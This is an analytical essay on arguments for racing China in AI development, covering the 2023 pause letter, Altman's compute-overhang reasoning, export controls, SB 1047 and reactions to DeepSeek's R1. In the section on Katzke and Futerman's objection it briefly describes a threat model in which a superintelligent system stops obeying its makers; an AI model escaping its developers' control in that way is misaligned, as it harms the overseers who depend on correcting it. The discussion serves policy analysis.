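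Ackman also left out the length of the lead. A rival two years behind would still be 18 months behind after a six-month pause. The organisers replied in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was too short for others to catch up and that nobody "wins" by building AI that might be uncontrollable. Zvi added that a lab could spend the six months improving GPT-4 and then train a better successor than it otherwise would have, so it would lose less than six months of progress. If a pause cut seriously into the lead, he wrote, "the lead wasn't worth much". In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader should give up some of its lead to be more careful.

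Bill Ackman compared pausing AI development to delaying the Manhattan Project while the Nazis caught up (Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*). In 1942 the fear of a German bomb was reasonable, and the project's founders could at least name their rival. But Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the Americans kept working on theirs after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

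No lab paused. Six months later, Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, had begun talking about "slowing down" AI and hoped that a British summit on AI safety would help, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). He thought it essential for China to take part. China required companies to get approval before releasing chatbots, which he took as proof that governments can slow AI down. This requirement makes it harder to assume that China would never accept delay. But it applied only to releases and served censorship as well as safety, so it doesn't show that Chinese labs would have stopped training.

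### Altman's argument about spare computing power

A month before the pause letter, Altman had published a reason for speed that did not depend on having a rival. He wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that people would adapt better to AGI if it came gradually. He worried about "takeoff", the period in which the first AGI leads to far more powerful successors. If takeoff lasts years, people can find and fix safety problems along the way, but if it lasts days, they may get only one attempt.

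He concluded, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the safest future combined an early AGI with a slow takeoff. One reason was that an early AGI would mean "less of a compute overhang", or less spare computing power waiting for AGI to use it. The argument has four steps:

1. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anybody builds AGI.
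2. AGI needs both chips and the right software.
3. If the software comes late, the first AGI can immediately run on an enormous stock of chips and improve very quickly.
4. If the software comes early, chips are scarce, and AGI can improve only about as fast as factories can make more of them.

One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, calculated that if the price of computing halves every two to three years, computing will be about 256 times cheaper after 20 years. Chips that cost $7 trillion today would then cost $27 billion, and a single company could buy more computing power than any country can afford now.

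The argument works only if the supply of chips grows regardless of what the AI lab does. In 2024 Altman reportedly wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to build chip factories. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay published that year, contrasted this plan with what he had said in 2023. If too many chips make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely, building more chip factories is the wrong thing to do.

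In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, several readers tried to reconcile the two positions. One, who worked on AI chips, argued that the danger comes from idle chips. If every new chip goes straight into use, developers discover problems as they scale up, and the specialised chips they buy might not be able to run a very different and more dangerous kind of AI. Another reader thought that holding back any technology creates a surplus for AGI to exploit later, so it is safer to advance everything at once. He also suspected that the factories would be built anyway.

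Their main opponent replied that they were comparing the wrong futures. The question was whether a world in which OpenAI was doing well would be safer with an extra $7 trillion of chip factories, not whether OpenAI should exist. He also pointed out that speeding up cannot always make takeoff slower. If a century of progress happened overnight, takeoff would last one day. He concluded that some bottleneck must be better left in place, and that Altman's own argument suggested it was chips. The reader who had wanted to advance everything conceded that "maybe I got carried away" and said that if the country were going to spend $7 trillion, he would rather put half of it into research on controllable AI.

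The best of these defences is that chips in constant use are safer than idle ones. Developers do learn more from busy chips than from idle ones. But a lab that invents a much better method can stop its other work and switch its chips to the new method, so busy chips are also a kind of reserve. The defence depends on the chips being too specialised to switch, a technical assumption that Altman's post did not mention.

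By the end of 2024, Sam Altman was giving another reason for building AI. The day after Trump won the election, he wrote that it was "critically important" for the United States to keep its lead in "developing AI with democratic values". A few weeks later, he said in an interview that the country needed the best AI infrastructure in the world, meaning power, chips and data centres (Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*).

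Altman kept recommending that AGI be built soon, but his two reasons lead to opposite conclusions about chips. A scarcity of chips protects against a sudden jump but is a weakness if the danger is China. Altman could have changed his mind about which danger was greater, and the 2023 post did mention the harm that an "autocratic regime" with a large lead might do. But the argument about spare computing power would then have been a reason against his new plans, and he would have needed to explain why he no longer accepted it.

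The post also promised that OpenAI would alter its plans "significantly" if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, for instance because its releases were accelerating an unsafe race. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared this to an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to do the right thing about the climate later. He feared that OpenAI would wait for "some final apocalyptic proof" that never came. The pause organisers tried to set a date for changing course, but OpenAI did not accept it.

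### Making AGI the finish line

Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* that by March 2024 Google, OpenAI's original rival, had "fallen behind" and no longer threatened to dominate the market. If keeping AGI away from Google had been the main reason to hurry, this would have been a time to ease off. But OpenAI had new competitors by then, and its chief executive was among many Americans who now gave China as the reason to hurry.

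Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, argued against AI safety regulation in a 2023 essay. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not, Transformer reports. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion piece critical of the industry, reports that he has also said policymakers who favour regulation start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China. If he is right, mentioning China is often enough to shift their focus, and they probably weren't weighing how far behind it was.

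In March 2024 Andreessen mocked people who defended OpenAI's secrecy by taking the comparison between AGI and the atomic bomb to its logical end. He wrote that American labs were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese", from which spies could carry secrets to Beijing, and so "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized". He later made clear that he didn't want the government to intervene. But nationalisation is reasonable if AGI really is like the bomb, because it would be reckless to leave such a weapon with a start-up that spies can easily enter, or to finish building it before improving security. People who find nationalisation absurd therefore have reason to doubt the comparison.

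In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give its owners a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. His case rested on a forecast about China's intentions, because he expected the Chinese Communist Party to "[wake] up to AGI", which implies that it hadn't yet done so.

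Soon afterwards Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres. It reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. The fund is some evidence that he believed his forecast, since he and his clients would lose money if AI stalled. It also gave him a reason to want others to believe the forecast.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, crediting it to a draft from the think tank RAND. Under this strategy, a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. They would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of its economic benefits if they accepted democracy. Countries that refused would face a much stronger military alliance.

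Amodei recommended widening the democracies' lead both by developing AI faster and by restricting their rival's access to chips. But the better the chip controls work, the less the democracies need to hurry, and they could spend the extra time on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity makes a race dangerous. Offering the rival a share of the benefits might reduce that enmity, though the threat of military superiority would probably increase it.

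In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Chinese programme that Altman had reportedly described to officials in 2017 had still not come to light. The recommendation did not bind Congress, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) noted in *The Manhattan Trap* that December that the more common view in Washington was still that the United States should stay ahead in technology generally.

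### The campaign against SB 1047

The argument about China also appeared in the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

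The veto is weak evidence that the warning worked. Opponents in California relied largely on economic arguments about innovation, and appeals to national security seem to have been more effective in Washington, according to Responsible Statecraft. The warning also did not include an estimate of how long safety testing would delay a release, and it can't be judged without one. The delay might be two weeks or a year, and only the longer delay would matter much against a lead of many months.

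Meta, the owner of Facebook, financed a similar national campaign. It gave more than $85 million to the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Meanwhile, Meta was publishing its best models as open weights, which Chinese companies could also use. Users removed the safety restrictions from one release within days.

A company that believed China must not catch up would have trouble explaining why it was giving its models away. Meta could answer that America gains when the rest of the world builds on American models. That view is coherent, but under it winning means having many users rather than keeping the technology from China.

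### Leach's study of the Senate hearings

The same appeals to the nation appeared in Congress, where the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, classifying the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouping passages by theme. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI promotes American values. She calls the third "AI nationalism".

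William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told senators to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, warned against copying China's AI rules. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the Communist Party's values and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy.

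The race argument also assumed that someone would build the technology whatever we do. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," Dally said, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," because companies were in a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal was right that no pause happened, but he was partly predicting his own actions, since he led a subcommittee that could have proposed one.

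Leach quotes witnesses and senators making these appeals, but her examples don't show how often they did so, because she gives no counts and chose the quotations as representative. Some of the quotations also have little to do with a race. For example, she classes Altman's plea that new laws should not hurt small companies and researchers as nationalism, though a politician in any country might make it.

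Her account of the witnesses also contains slips. She writes that they "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 names, of which she places eight wholly in the industry and three partly in it. She also assigns Dally's remark about the American lead to the first hearing, although he testified at the third. These don't undermine the quotations, but they are a reason not to use the study to measure the industry's influence.

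### What people knew about Chinese models

Public evidence in 2023 suggested that the United States had a comfortable lead over China in AI. Baidu's chatbot had disappointed the company's investors, and export controls had just cut China off from the best chips. American organisations were producing about four times as many notable models as Chinese ones, according to a count cited by He and Heeks. Helen Toner of CSET, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, wrote that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about Chinese AI should not decide how the United States regulated AI.

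Warnings that China would overtake the United States during a six-month pause had little to support them. Rounds's estimate of a disadvantage of up to a year is also odd, because a six-month pause should set a country back about six months, and a country with a longer lead would still be ahead afterwards. Schmidt made the milder claim that China would benefit. Almost any rival benefits when the leader stops, but he did not weigh that benefit against the dangers he had just described.

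Forecasts that China would become a close rival have proved more accurate. David Sacks put the American lead at only a few months by January 2025. A defender of the 2023 replies could fairly argue that the United States would have been wrong to take its lead for granted. But Chinese labs stayed close partly by learning from American models, and a pause in training larger ones would have left them less to learn from.

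The call for speed was much the same in spring 2023, when Chinese chatbots looked weak, as in late 2024, when China had narrowed the gap. Some individuals' views did change. Aschenbrenner had criticised the pause letter in 2023 partly because he thought raising the alarm too early would make people ignore later warnings. By 2024 he was more alarmed, and he responded with a plan to build AI faster.

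### Katzke and Futerman's objection

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman assume, as people like Aschenbrenner do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. They argue that under these assumptions, racing endangers the racing state in three ways.

War comes first. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would regard the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only under one of three conditions:

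- **The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean.** In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely for something that needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- **The rival thinks it might win.** That requires a very close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

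Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to force, though players in a game risk much less than governments do.

They next warn of losing control of the AI. A system that can defeat any army would threaten its makers' survival if it stopped obeying them. It would also have to improve very suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump leaves the least time to learn how to control it. Altman's 2023 post had also linked speed to danger.

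Finally, winning the race could threaten democracy, even though Americans usually want to win in order to protect it. Whoever controlled AGI would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, and a fast, secret project would give the public little say. In 2017, OpenAI's founders likewise feared that one of them might become a dictator.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Then:

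- holding back is worth 10p on average;
- racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, which means p must be above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will hold back. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, it would need to be more than 50% sure. In a prisoner's dilemma, holding back is never the better choice, however sure a state is that the other will do the same.

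Because the payoffs are assumed, the calculation can't prove that restraint is wise. It does show that racing is justified only if winning alone is better than mutual restraint or the rival is very likely to race.

A supporter of racing can defend the second possibility with an example from the paper. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. The United States should then build it, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. Katzke and Futerman accept this reasoning but answer that an agreement with inspections could lower the 20%. In this example, holding back would be the better choice only if the agreement brought China's chance of building superintelligence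 below 10%.

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told senators in 2023 that an international pause would be "very difficult" to verify. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections don't have to be perfect, because a state would break the agreement only if it thought the other side was breaking it. They expect satellites to spot the largest data centres, and also suggest using whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips.

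One weakness of that reply is that a superintelligence project might be hard to detect. They concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses look alike, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out. It might not if companies reach superintelligence by steadily improving commercial models in the same data centres that serve their customers. They also acknowledge that better algorithms, or a way of spreading training across many sites, would make a secret project easier to hide. A government that took this problem seriously would have good reason to fear cheating, but also to pay for research on inspections, whereas the commission recommended a programme to build AGI.

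Their objection applies most strongly to Aschenbrenner's argument, Amodei's case for military superiority and the commission's AGI programme, which all assume that AI could decide who dominates whom. Opponents of SB 1047 needed only the weaker claim that the leading country would be richer and more influential. A race for wealth and influence is less likely to start a war, but losing it would also be less disastrous, so it justifies taking fewer risks.

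## How Americans reacted to DeepSeek's models in 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. Within about a week, American politicians and executives who had argued about China for years were commenting on it. Most of them had already told the government what they wanted, so their reactions are good evidence of whether new facts changed their advice.

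### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, an open-weight model it had released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to leading American models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model much cheaper to train and run.

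DeepSeek then trained V3 to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which wrote 16 answers to each training question in subjects such as maths and programming. Software checked which answers were right, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. On problems from AIME, an American school maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 the researchers added thousands of worked examples and further rounds of training.

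They compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's best released reasoning model:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in maths and nearly matched it in competitive programming, but did worse in science, code editing and factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because it had trouble using o1 from China.

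### The $5.6 million figure

The most widely quoted number about DeepSeek was the $5.576 million it reported as the cost of training V3. The company had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 H800 chips for a little under two months. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls.

The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate about 2.5 million hours from V3's size and training data, close to the reported number. V3 was also efficient. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a comparable model from Meta took 30.84 million hours, 11 times as many, on better chips.

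The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek wrote that it excluded earlier research and experiments. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model, shows how much computing such experiments can take. The model's developers tried four values for one setting in one stage of training, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. DeepSeek's figure also excludes R1's additional training, which the company later said cost $294,000.

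DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost for V3 also excludes the price of the chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm the reports. At $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 used for V3 would have cost around $41 million. The whole stock would have cost nearly 180 times the quoted figure. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei therefore rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost only "a few $10M's" to train.

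### The market fall

On January 27, American stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion.

V3 and its cost figure had been public for a month by then. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering. He suspected R1 drew so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, unlike o1's. The fall in Nvidia's shares baffled him, because he expected companies to respond to cheaper training by building smarter models with just as many chips. By October the shares had recovered comfortably, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

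Later Chinese models caused much less alarm. Thierer, a policy analyst, told Congress that within days of R1's release Alibaba had announced a model that outperformed it, although he relied on a report of Alibaba's own claim. DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, but none of them set off a comparable fall in share prices or rush of political statements. These models were as relevant to the size of the American lead as the first R1 was, so the reaction in January 2025 was partly due to surprise.

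### Reactions to R1

Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, called for a race before most Americans had heard of R1. On January 21 he took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." He told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that he made his recommendations because the new White House planned to support new technology and wanted the industry's advice.

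The advertisement led readers to a letter on Scale AI's website. Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He asked for more and better-directed federal spending, a task force on jobs, government data that AI systems could use, cheap energy, and safety rules that would not stifle innovation. Despite the race with China, he still wanted the government to develop standards for testing the most advanced models.

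One of his arguments also favoured his own business. He wrote that leading technology companies put about 30% of their AI investment into data, whereas the American government spent roughly 90% of its money on algorithms. If the government copied the companies, it would buy far more data, which is what Scale AI sells.

After R1 came out, Wang called DeepSeek "a wake up call for America" but said it "doesn't change the strategy", Fox Business reported. He said the country should "race faster" and tighten export controls on chips. Export controls were not among the five requests in his letter. That April he asked Congress for a "national AI data reserve", enough power for data centres, and protection from a patchwork of state rules, according to The Japan Times.

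Trump called R1 a "wake-up call for our industries". He had already revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, planned to use emergency powers to speed up the construction of power plants for data centres, and announced a privately funded $500 billion building programme.

The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China asked the national security adviser to consider further controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on. Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) criticised this as intensifying a policy that was making Chinese companies more competitive. The committee later concluded that DeepSeek had got around the existing controls by buying Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

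The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and, because anyone could download it, a "profound gift to the world". His praise was surprising, because he had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. He could argue that a model everyone can use gives China little control over anyone, but then a strong Chinese open-weight model is a poor reason for alarm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the lesson was that open models were overtaking closed ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. In March, Meta cited DeepSeek in support of policies it had sought before R1, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

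Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was an impressive model for its price. He welcomed the competition, promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward, and said that computing power mattered more than ever.

| Speaker | Position before R1 | Reading of R1 | Advice or action afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Joined an administration pledged to revoke Biden's AI order | Race is close; revoking the order was right | Fewer rules | Fox Business |
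| Marc Andreessen | Against AI safety regulation, citing China | A Sputnik moment and a gift | His firm funded candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" | Posts on X; Transformer |
| Alexandr Wang | Spend more and better to win the "AI war" | A wake-up call that leaves the strategy unchanged | Race faster; tighten chip controls | Scale AI; Fox Business |
| Sam Altman | US needs the best AI infrastructure | Impressive for its price | Faster releases; more computing power | Posts on X |
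| Dario Amodei | Stronger chip controls | An expected step in falling costs | Still stronger chip controls | Amodei |
| Donald Trump | Revoke Biden's order; build data centres and power plants | A wake-up call for industry | Focus on "competing to win" | Fortune |
| Nvidia | Export controls are "misguided" | DeepSeek complied with the controls | Let Nvidia sell China its H20 chip | Transformer; Amodei; Phenomenal World |
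| Yann LeCun and Meta | Publish models as open weights | Open models are overtaking closed ones | Policies Meta had already sought | Posts on X; Platformer |
| House committee on China | Support for chip controls | DeepSeek got around them | Consider more controls | Internet Governance Project; Phenomenal World |

### Sacks and Biden's order

Sacks argued that R1 showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In his view, China obviously would not.

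Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* notes that Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order. He did so on the day R1 came out, so R1 could not have influenced his decision. Sacks claimed instead that R1 later showed the decision was right, which would be true only if the order had slowed American companies down.

There is little sign that Biden's executive order of October 2023 slowed American AI companies. It required them to tell the government about their most powerful models and share safety test results, but they did not need permission to release anything. Sacks did not name a model that the order had delayed. OpenAI released o1 while the order was in force, and Sacks used o1 to measure how far ahead the United States was.

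Sacks's comparison with China was also wrong. Fortune objected that China had recently adopted AI rules, and Chinese companies already needed approval before offering a chatbot to the public. So DeepSeek had caught up in a country with stricter rules on releases than the United States had. China's rules may be mostly about censorship and hardly affect research, but Biden's reporting rules did not restrict research either.

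Sacks's estimate that the United States was three to six months ahead is more useful than his conclusion about the order. In January he also said that Chinese companies were "catching up very, very fast". If so, the lead should have shrunk over the following months, but according to PC Gamer he gave the same estimate after May 2025, again while arguing for fewer rules. This suggests that the Chinese labs were keeping pace rather than catching up, which is less alarming, although the race was still close.

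### Amodei and the chip controls

Amodei had called for stronger export controls in an op-ed a few weeks before R1. He now wrote that DeepSeek's models made the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. It seems odd to conclude that chips matter more because a company has managed with fewer of them, but he set out his reasoning in steps:

1. Spending more on training produces steadily better models.
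2. New methods keep making it cheaper to train a model of any given quality, by a factor of about four each year.
3. Companies use the savings to train better models, so they don't buy fewer chips.
4. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
5. American companies will have millions of chips by then, and China will have them only if it can buy them abroad.

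On this view, a more efficient method makes every chip more valuable. If American labs have 40 times as many chips as Chinese labs, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, the American labs keep the same advantage.

Amodei also argued that DeepSeek had not broken the trend in the second step, calling V3 "on-trend at best". If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, which fits his "few $10M's", and costs fall fourfold in a year, an equally good model should cost $7.5 million a year later. He judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two, so the trend predicts a cost of $3.75 million, which is less than DeepSeek reported spending.

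That conclusion depends on training getting four times cheaper each year, a rate Amodei called a guess. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms made training 1.68 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the expected training cost would be about $8.9 million, and DeepSeek did better than that. Amodei preferred the higher rate because he thought progress had sped up and the older estimate left out improvements in hardware and engineering. Even so, he had not proved that DeepSeek's cost simply followed the trend.

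The argument is also stronger if winning means having the better model, because the side with more chips keeps its advantage. If winning means reaching a fixed level of ability, cheaper training helps the side with fewer chips get there too. If the number of chips needed fell fourfold each year, a system that first required a million would require 250,000 after one year and about 60,000 after two, not far above DeepSeek's reported stock. The controls would then delay China by a couple of years. Amodei acknowledged that an American lead might be temporary, but he hoped that AI systems able to build better AI could make it last. He did not discuss how China might react to the prospect of permanent inferiority, which is the danger that Katzke and Futerman put first.

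Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so tighter controls would help Amodei's company as well as the United States. But he made several claims that evidence could refute, including one that the gap in chips would "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres. He described DeepSeek's staff as curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology, and warned instead about the authoritarian government they answered to.

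### Did R1 show that the controls had failed?

The consultancy ML Strategies wrote that DeepSeek might lead Trump to "tighten, loosen, or keep in place" the controls on chips. People drew all three conclusions because they disagreed about what the controls had done.

Phenomenal World argues that R1 discredited US export controls on chips whether or not they had worked, because DeepSeek had either innovated without American chips or obtained banned ones. But DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and used older Nvidia A100s for preparatory experiments. It could therefore have bought American chips legally. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work was "fully export control compliant".

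A record of which chips DeepSeek bought, and when, would settle much of the dispute. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had a mixture of three kinds. H800s bought before October 2023 would point to a loophole that the government had since closed. H20s, which were weaker, were still legal to sell to China in January 2025, so if DeepSeek had mostly those, the government would have to decide whether to close that loophole too by banning them. H100s had never been legal to sell to China, so any that DeepSeek owned would point to smuggling, and a large number would mean that the government needed better enforcement.

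Even a complete list would not show whether the controls had slowed DeepSeek down. Supporters of the controls often quote its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a debate at Johns Hopkins University in which Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund used the remark. The remark is good evidence that Liang felt short of chips, because he had no obvious reason to admit a weakness. But he made it before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, and the company could have overcome the shortage by then.

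Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls were already working. He wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, and guessed that the largest of them had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If so, the controls had barely held DeepSeek back by January 2025. He argued more convincingly that R1 came too early to show whether the stricter rules of October 2023 worked. DeepSeek trained V3 late in 2024, probably on chips it had bought before those rules, and those chips would keep working for years.

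The consultant Paul Triolo argued instead that the controls had forced Chinese companies to innovate and work together. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* has some evidence for this. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers made copies of open-source AI projects to work on much more often than before. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese researchers also focused more on making AI run with less computing power after the 2022 controls.

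These results fit Triolo's view, but other events could have caused some of the change. The results also don't show that the controls left China better off. A lab with plenty of chips could use the same efficient methods to train a larger model. Triolo would need to show that Chinese researchers made discoveries they would not have made without the controls, and that these discoveries helped China more than the missing chips would have.

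The size of the American lead over several years would be a better test of the controls. If their effect grows over time, as Gorman claimed, the lead should widen as American labs install chips that China can't buy. Sacks estimated the lead at three to six months in January 2025, Triolo said in June that most experts put it at three, and Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China was behind by "several months or more". In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of one kind of programming, Axios reported. The lead doesn't clearly widen in these figures, which counts against the more confident supporters of the controls. However, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling H20s to China in the summer of 2025, so nobody has tested the policy Amodei recommended.

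R1 refuted the idea that export controls could keep China from building models close to the best American ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* draws that limited conclusion and leaves open whether China would have been further ahead without the controls.

### OpenAI's comments of March 2025

Early in 2025, the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on March 13 with 15 pages of proposals. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that Lehane cited China in support of every proposal.

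Lehane described R1 as "at best on par with several US models". He wrote that it mattered because it showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", but he did not estimate the lead in months. He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled", a much harsher description than Amodei's.

*OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports Lehane's argument that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work whatever the law said. He argued that if American companies could not do the same under fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over".

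An American court can't do much about what a lab in China trains on, and DeepSeek's researchers have written that they trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books. But American companies could also pay for the work they use, so the choice is partly about who bears the cost. Lehane didn't show that the race would be over, because he estimated neither how much worse models would be without unlicensed material nor how much licences would cost. R1 is also weak evidence for his claim, because DeepSeek's best-known advances were in engineering and training methods.

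Lehane also wanted Congress to protect AI companies from state laws, particularly laws on the safety of the most powerful models, such as California's failed SB 1047. In exchange, companies could volunteer to work with the federal government on testing and security. He counted 781 state AI bills that year and noted that states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. That's true, but most bills never become law, and he didn't estimate how much the ones that did would delay a model. A single federal standard would replace differing state laws just as well as a voluntary scheme, and it could still require safety tests.

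His case for data centres was better. New power lines can take ten years or more, so he proposed faster permits and a national programme to build them. If computing power matters as much as OpenAI and Amodei believe, a country that can't supply enough electricity will lose some of its lead. The proposals would make sense even if China were far behind, because American companies need the power for their own customers.

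Lehane wanted to keep strict export controls on China, and perhaps extend them to more chips, but remove the caps on how many chips friendly countries could buy. He wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American AI, which OpenAI sells.

Lehane wrote that the proposals on this list came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, except the one on copyright, which updated it. OpenAI had first published the blueprint a week before R1's release, so it had not drawn up the list in response to R1. Platformer observed that both OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known. Just Security found similar priorities in comments from companies, think tanks and others, which converged on energy and infrastructure, federal laws that override state ones, and export controls.

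### Why a narrower lead can justify urgency

Someone who has supported a policy for years can still be right that new evidence makes it more urgent. A doctor who has long advised a patient to stop smoking, for example, has more reason to insist after a bad scan.

Delays matter more when America's lead over China is narrower. If a safety review holds up every new American model by one month, it uses up a twelfth of a one-year lead but a third of a three-month lead. People who had thought China was more than a year behind had good reason after R1 to worry more about such delays, to protect American research from theft, and to look for gaps in the export controls.

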